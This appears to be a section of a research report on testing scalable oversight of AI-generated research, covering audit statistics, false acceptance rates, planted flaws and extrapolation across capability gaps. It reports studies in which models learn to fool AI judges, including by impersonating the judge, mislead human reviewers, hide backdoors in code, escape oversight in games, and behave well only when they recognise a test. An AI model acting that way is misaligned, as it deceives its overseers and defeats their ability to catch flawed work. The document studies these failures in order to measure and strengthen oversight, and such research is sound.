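If a quarter of the contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Audits on this scale can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but will probably miss a single dangerous contribution. If a laboratory audited 17 of 1,000 contributions at random, each would have a 1.7% chance of being selected. Auditors can improve on this by choosing important work, or work that shows signs of careless review.

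The evidence for comprehension audits is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues document a decline in human review comments that makes such audits seem necessary, but the decline doesn't show whether audits would work. They also cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. If this also applies to AI researchers, the prospect of an audit could improve even reviews that are never audited. A laboratory could test this by auditing some teams and not others, planting flaws in both groups' work, and comparing how many each group finds.

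Even a perfect audit result would show only that people understand the work, and they can understand it and still be wrong. Physicists in 1880, for example, would have passed an audit on the aether, which does not exist. But someone who can't explain what an experiment did can't notice that its conclusion is false or judge whether an AI critic's objection to it is sound.

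## What evidence would support a claim of scalable oversight

People who understand a piece of research can still judge it wrongly, so a company that relies on human oversight needs evidence that its reviewers' verdicts are accurate. Ding and colleagues complain that descriptions of automated research often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without saying what the person verifies, what they can see or how anyone tracks their accuracy. They argue that human review is one more stage of verification, and its reliability has to be established.

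### A claim that a test could refute

A claim that people can oversee AI-generated research is testable only if it specifies the task, the reviewers, the assistance they get, the AI system that produces the research, and the highest false acceptance rate the company will tolerate. For example, a company might claim that machine learning engineers with three years' experience, working for two hours with a particular AI critic, accept at most 1% of the unsound experiment reports written by a particular model that has been trained to win their approval.

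Changing any part of this claim makes it a different one. The same engineers might accept far more unsound reports if they had only 20 minutes, or if the reports were about cryptography. A rate of 1% may be fine for code but much too high for a decision to release a model. The company should set the rate before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to tolerate whatever rate the test found.

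The claim also needs a minimum acceptance recall (the share of sound work that reviewers accept), since a reviewer who rejects everything never accepts anything unsound. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a study of 280 AI-assisted runs of social science research, counted a person's refusal to publish a flawed run as a success. This is a sensible way to count harm, but it must be reported with how many sound runs people accepted.

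### The comparisons a test needs

A study should have unaided people, the AI alone, and people using the AI judge the same outputs. The first two groups are baselines for measuring whether the AI improves people's verdicts and whether people improve the AI's. In Recchia's first study, people using the AI gave slightly worse verdicts than the AI alone.

The human groups need equal time, including time spent reading the critic's comments, or the test may only show that longer reviews are better. The AI working alone should get as much computation as the assistance used. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike proposed deliberately making model responses better or worse, then measuring how quickly and accurately people evaluate them. If the people and the model stay the same, any difference comes from the form of assistance.

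Overall accuracy can be misleading even with these comparisons. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it, so there is no oversight. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for, it chose the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore be more accurate than most oversight methods that use a weak judge.

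They propose to measure how much a model gains by telling the truth:

agent score difference = log(belief when the model argues for the true answer) − log(belief when it argues for the false one)

If a judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to an honest model's answer and 0.6 to a lying model's answer, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero on this measure because the judge fully believes both answers.

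Recchia and colleagues want oversight methods to do better than simply deferring to the model. This seems to conflict with this objection to using accuracy, but reporting results separately for sound and unsound outputs satisfies both. If 95% of a model's outputs are sound, a reviewer who always defers to it is right 95% of the time but accepts every unsound output, which is a false acceptance rate of 100%.

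These tests have to be fairly large. If assistance cuts the false acceptance rate from 10% to 5%, each group must judge about 430 unsound outputs for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Alignment Project, an international fund for AI safety research, warns that human auditors may find it hard to stay attentive when nearly all the work they see is fine. A test in which half the outputs are unsound will therefore probably make reviewers look better than they are in practice. But if only 1% are unsound, each group would have to review about 43,000 outputs to see 430 unsound ones. A laboratory could run the main test with a high share of unsound outputs and a smaller test with a low share, to measure how far the catch rate falls.

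### Where the correct verdicts come from

Every comparison requires ground truth, and researchers have four main ways to get it.

One way to test oversight is to compare the reviewers' judgments with those of experts who know more, as in sandwiching. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using such tests to compare how much different oversight methods help non-specialists. But specialists make mistakes too. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, three economists or quantitative social scientists with PhD-level training judged all 280 runs without knowing how each had been produced. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.67, or about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is roughly twice as far as the NeurIPS committees got in 2021, but the experts still disagreed about many runs.

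Mistakes in the labels limit how low a false acceptance rate a test can confirm. Suppose 5% of the outputs that specialists call unsound are actually sound, and reviewers accept 90% of those. Even if the reviewers accept only 1% of the truly unsound outputs, their measured rate will be about 5.5%. A more basic limit is that such a test can show that assistance raises non-specialists to the level of specialists, but not that it raises specialists above their own level, which is what a company with superhuman research to review needs to know.

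Labels are more certain when the flaws are planted. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified original, and changing one thing in a copy. It also compares a neutral request with an explicit instruction to audit, which can show whether reviewers find flaws only when told to look for them.

A test with planted flaws should record reviewers' final verdicts as well as whether they noticed a problem. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts disagreed with 44% of the errors planted in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos and with 10% of its correct assessments. But they revised their own ratings about equally often in both cases (21% and 17%).

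The main weakness of planted flaws is that they may not resemble real ones. Litvak doesn't know how the 100 errors planted in psychology papers compare with the errors psychologists actually make. Ebadian and colleagues describe their own accuracy figures as optimistic, partly because each flawed proposal had a single isolated problem. And nobody can plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of. Planted flaws are therefore better evidence that reviewers are unreliable than that they are reliable.

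Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research finished after the model's training data ends. Reviewers judge a proposal or an interim result with only the information available at the time, and their judgments can then be checked against the finished project. This can test the kind of prediction that TASTE's researchers disagreed about. But few suitable projects exist, and each new model leaves fewer because its training data ends later. Older models leave more, but they are less like the systems a company wants to oversee. The models and reviewers must not be able to look up the result, and a published result can be wrong.

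Finally, researchers can wait for somebody to replicate the work. Replication exposes lucky results and undisclosed changes to the method, but it is slow and expensive, and it keeps the original experiment's assumptions.

Using several of these sources together helps because they have different weaknesses. If reviewers accept 1% of outputs with planted flaws but 15% of finished projects later found to be wrong, the planted flaws were probably too easy to spot.

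#### Why agreement does not count

Agreement among reviewers is much easier to measure than correctness, but it is good evidence of correctness only if the reviewers make different mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be unanimous about 52% of outputs, and 98% of their unanimous verdicts will be right.

Now suppose the three reviewers also share a false assumption that makes them all wrong about one output in ten. They will be unanimous more often, about 57% of the time, but only 81% of their unanimous verdicts will be right. Someone who measured only agreement would conclude that the reviewers had improved. Physicists' agreement about the aether also rested on a shared false assumption. Reviewers who all use the same critic may likewise agree more often just because they adopt the same mistakes.

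### Generators trained to win approval

The flawed outputs in a test should come from a generator with an incentive to get them accepted. A cooperative model's errors are mostly accidental, and reviewers may catch them far more easily than errors that remain after a model is trained for approval.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them only when a fixed AI judge accepted their answers as correct. When the model had half a billion parameters and the judge had three billion, the judge accepted 27% of wrong answers at first and 86% after 100 to 150 training steps. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%. The wrong answers were fluent and often nearly right. One that a stronger judge accepted gave the correct numbers of drawings, 5, 8 and 28, but added them to get 31 instead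 of 41. Testing the three-billion-parameter judge only before training would have underestimated its false acceptance rate after training by a factor of about three.

Larger models behave similarly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on harder mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, the trained model had learned to include comments impersonating the judge in about 90% of its answers. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length. A laboratory that plans to train its critics should therefore also test them after that training.

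Telling a model to deceive reviewers is easier than training it to, but may make it a poor adversary. When Kenton and colleagues told their model to give wrong answers, it sometimes revealed the deception by mentioning the instruction. When they then trained it to win the judge's approval, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. A model told to deceive is still a useful first test, because reviewers who cannot catch it are unlikely to catch one trained to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger version of this test, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a body of research and another team looks for them with AI assistance.

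The test can use a harmless task in place of a harmful one. To find out whether reviewers would catch an attack hidden in a model's code, a laboratory could train the model to delete a harmless marked file without the reviewers noticing. If the hard part of both tasks is gaining forbidden access without the reviewers noticing, success at deleting the file suggests that the model could also carry out a real attack.

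Researchers can also vary how strongly the generator is rewarded for misleading people. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward* did this in an environment based on the word game Codenames, using simulated overseers with various flaws. Oversight methods could fully make up for these flaws, but doing so took more computation. However, the experimenters chose the flaws, while a laboratory does not know all of its reviewers' weaknesses.

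#### A disputed experiment with people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 35 people check a model's answers to questions about long stories, with three minutes per answer, and ten students check programs, with ten minutes per program. After training on rewards meant to resemble human approval, the models were hardly more accurate, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. With one reward model, the share of wrong answers that people accepted on the stories rose from 41% to 65%. On programs, the share rose by 18 percentage points.

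Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with that paper's training. The reward model never saw the stories, and for about 86–88% of the questions, the model being trained saw a version of the story too short to answer from. It could therefore learn to persuade but had little chance to learn to answer correctly. When they corrected this for one of the three settings and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

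Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It matters less for a test of oversight, which may deliberately use an unusually deceptive generator. People who could consult the story accepted many more of the model's wrong answers, regardless of how it had learned to persuade them. Researchers should still check whether the generator could have succeeded honestly, because without that check the results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary model will mislead its reviewers.

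### What a clean audit proves

A laboratory can also audit work that its reviewers have already accepted. Suppose it chooses 300 accepted outputs at random, has specialists examine each one in depth, and finds nothing wrong. The true share of unsound outputs could still be about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, the chance that all 300 would be sound is

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

In general, n clean audits rule out a rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

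| Highest plausible share of unsound outputs | Clean audits needed | Expert time at 20 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 1,200 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 6,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 60,000 hours |

The 6,000 hours are about a year's work for three people, and the 60,000 are a year's work for thirty. If the 300 audits found one unsound output, the limit would rise from 1% to about 1.6%.

These figures assume that the auditors miss nothing and that the outputs are independent. If an audit catches only 70% of unsound outputs, 300 clean ones rule out only rates above about 1.4%. If the 300 outputs came from 30 projects, and each project's outputs are either all sound or all unsound, the laboratory has in effect audited only 30 independent outputs, and the limit is nearly 10%.

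A clean audit may also reflect the quality of the generator more than the skill of the reviewers. Suppose 99.5% of a model's outputs are sound before review. A reviewer who accepted everything would still have a 22% chance of passing an audit of 300 accepted outputs. The audit measures acceptance precision (the share of accepted outputs that are sound), not the false acceptance rate (the share of unsound outputs that are accepted). To show that the false acceptance rate is below about 1%, reviewers would have to reject all of 300 outputs known to be unsound.

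The result holds only for outputs from the same source. A new generator, a different kind of task, more hurried reviewers or further training on the reviewers' verdicts would each require another audit. The false acceptance rate of Wang's judge tripled within 150 training steps, although the judge had not changed.

### From tested tasks to tasks nobody can judge

Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than people. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate to tasks that nobody can judge. They can measure how well oversight works at several gaps in ability between the overseer and the generator, then estimate how well it would work at a larger gap.

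In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used four games in which one AI model oversees another. One was a debate with an AI judge. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for hidden malfunctions in programs. In Wargames, it tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company.

They gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess:

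chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

They then compared these ratings with general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. More capable models were better overseers in all four games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable opponents were hardly any harder to oversee. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from extra ability than overseers did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, rather than because their working backdoors were harder to spot.

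For a target model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Estimated success | Success of an overseer who guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Low |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Low |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Low |

Debate looks best, but its judges would do barely better than guessing. A 400-point lead means people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven, which is a large but not absurd gap. The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps, where each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so even three steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 73% of the time.

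Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that debate gave the truth a larger advantage as debaters became more persuasive, whereas consultancy showed no such trend. Their experiment was small, with 100 questions, one judge model and five versions of the debaters. They stress that the result offers no guarantee for superhuman systems.

#### What would break the trend

Overseers may stop improving. Engels and colleagues expect ability in any game to level off eventually, but they assumed no levelling off in their estimates. Suppose an overseer starts 200 points ahead of its opponent, which gives it a 76% chance of winning, and both improve at the same rate. If the overseer then reaches its limit and the opponent gains another 400 points, the overseer's chance falls to 24%. Results from before the overseer reached its limit would not have predicted this drop.

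Human reviewers make this more likely, because people do not become much more capable with each generation of AI. Any improvement has to come from better assistance, which reviewers must still understand well enough to use. Engels and colleagues tested only AI overseers. Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and generator had similar designs and training data, so people overseeing superhuman AI might fail in quite different ways.

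The gap in ability may also be the wrong measure. In one of Wang's comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage over its generator was fooled 3.5 times sooner. How far judges could eventually be fooled was more closely related to how well they initially told right answers from wrong ones than to the gap, although 12 combinations of judge and generator were too few to separate the two explanations. After training, three judges of similar size, with seven or eight billion parameters, accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the same small model's wrong answers.

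A trend becomes more credible if it predicts results that researchers have not yet seen. They can fit it to small gaps, write down a prediction for a larger one and then test it. Wang tried something similar, using measurements taken before training to predict how far each judge could be fooled. The best of eight candidate measures had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results Wang used to choose it. In a blind test on three new judges, it predicted no better than the judges' initial accuracy, and the overall result was inconclusive.

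Even if the curve correctly predicts the result at a larger gap, all its points come from tasks with known answers, and it would still have to hold for tasks without them. A false step in mathematics is wrong whoever judges it, but Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to distinguish persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjective fields. The curve could also fail to hold if a generator recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, or if new kinds of argument appear only in models more capable than any yet tested.

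A laboratory can keep each extrapolation short by repeating the tests on every new model before relying on its work. This reduces the risk at each step, but Engels and colleagues point out that if the same risk recurs, the chance of keeping control falls exponentially. With a 10% chance of failure per generation, the chance of seven generations without a failure is about 48%.

None of the main kinds of study yet meets all the requirements. Studies that compare people, AI, and the two together mostly use cooperative generators, while studies that train a generator against its judge mostly don't include people.

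| Kind of study | Correct answers known? | People, AI and both compared? | Generator sought approval for flawed work? | Several gaps in ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between review committees | No | People only | No | No |
| People answering questions with a chatbot (Bowman and colleagues, Recchia and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Planted flaws in papers or code | Yes, for the planted flaws | Sometimes | Sometimes, when the author hides the flaw on purpose | Rarely |
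| Debates with human judges | Yes | Partly | Yes, by instruction | Rarely |
| People judging a model before and after training (Wen, Zhong and colleagues) | Yes | People only | Yes, by training | No |
| AI judging a model in training (Kenton and colleagues, Wang) | Yes | AI only | Yes, by training | A few |
| Oversight games (Engels and colleagues) | Mostly | AI only | Yes, by instruction | Yes |
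| In-depth audit of accepted research | As far as the auditors are reliable | No | Only if the laboratory's own training rewards it | No |
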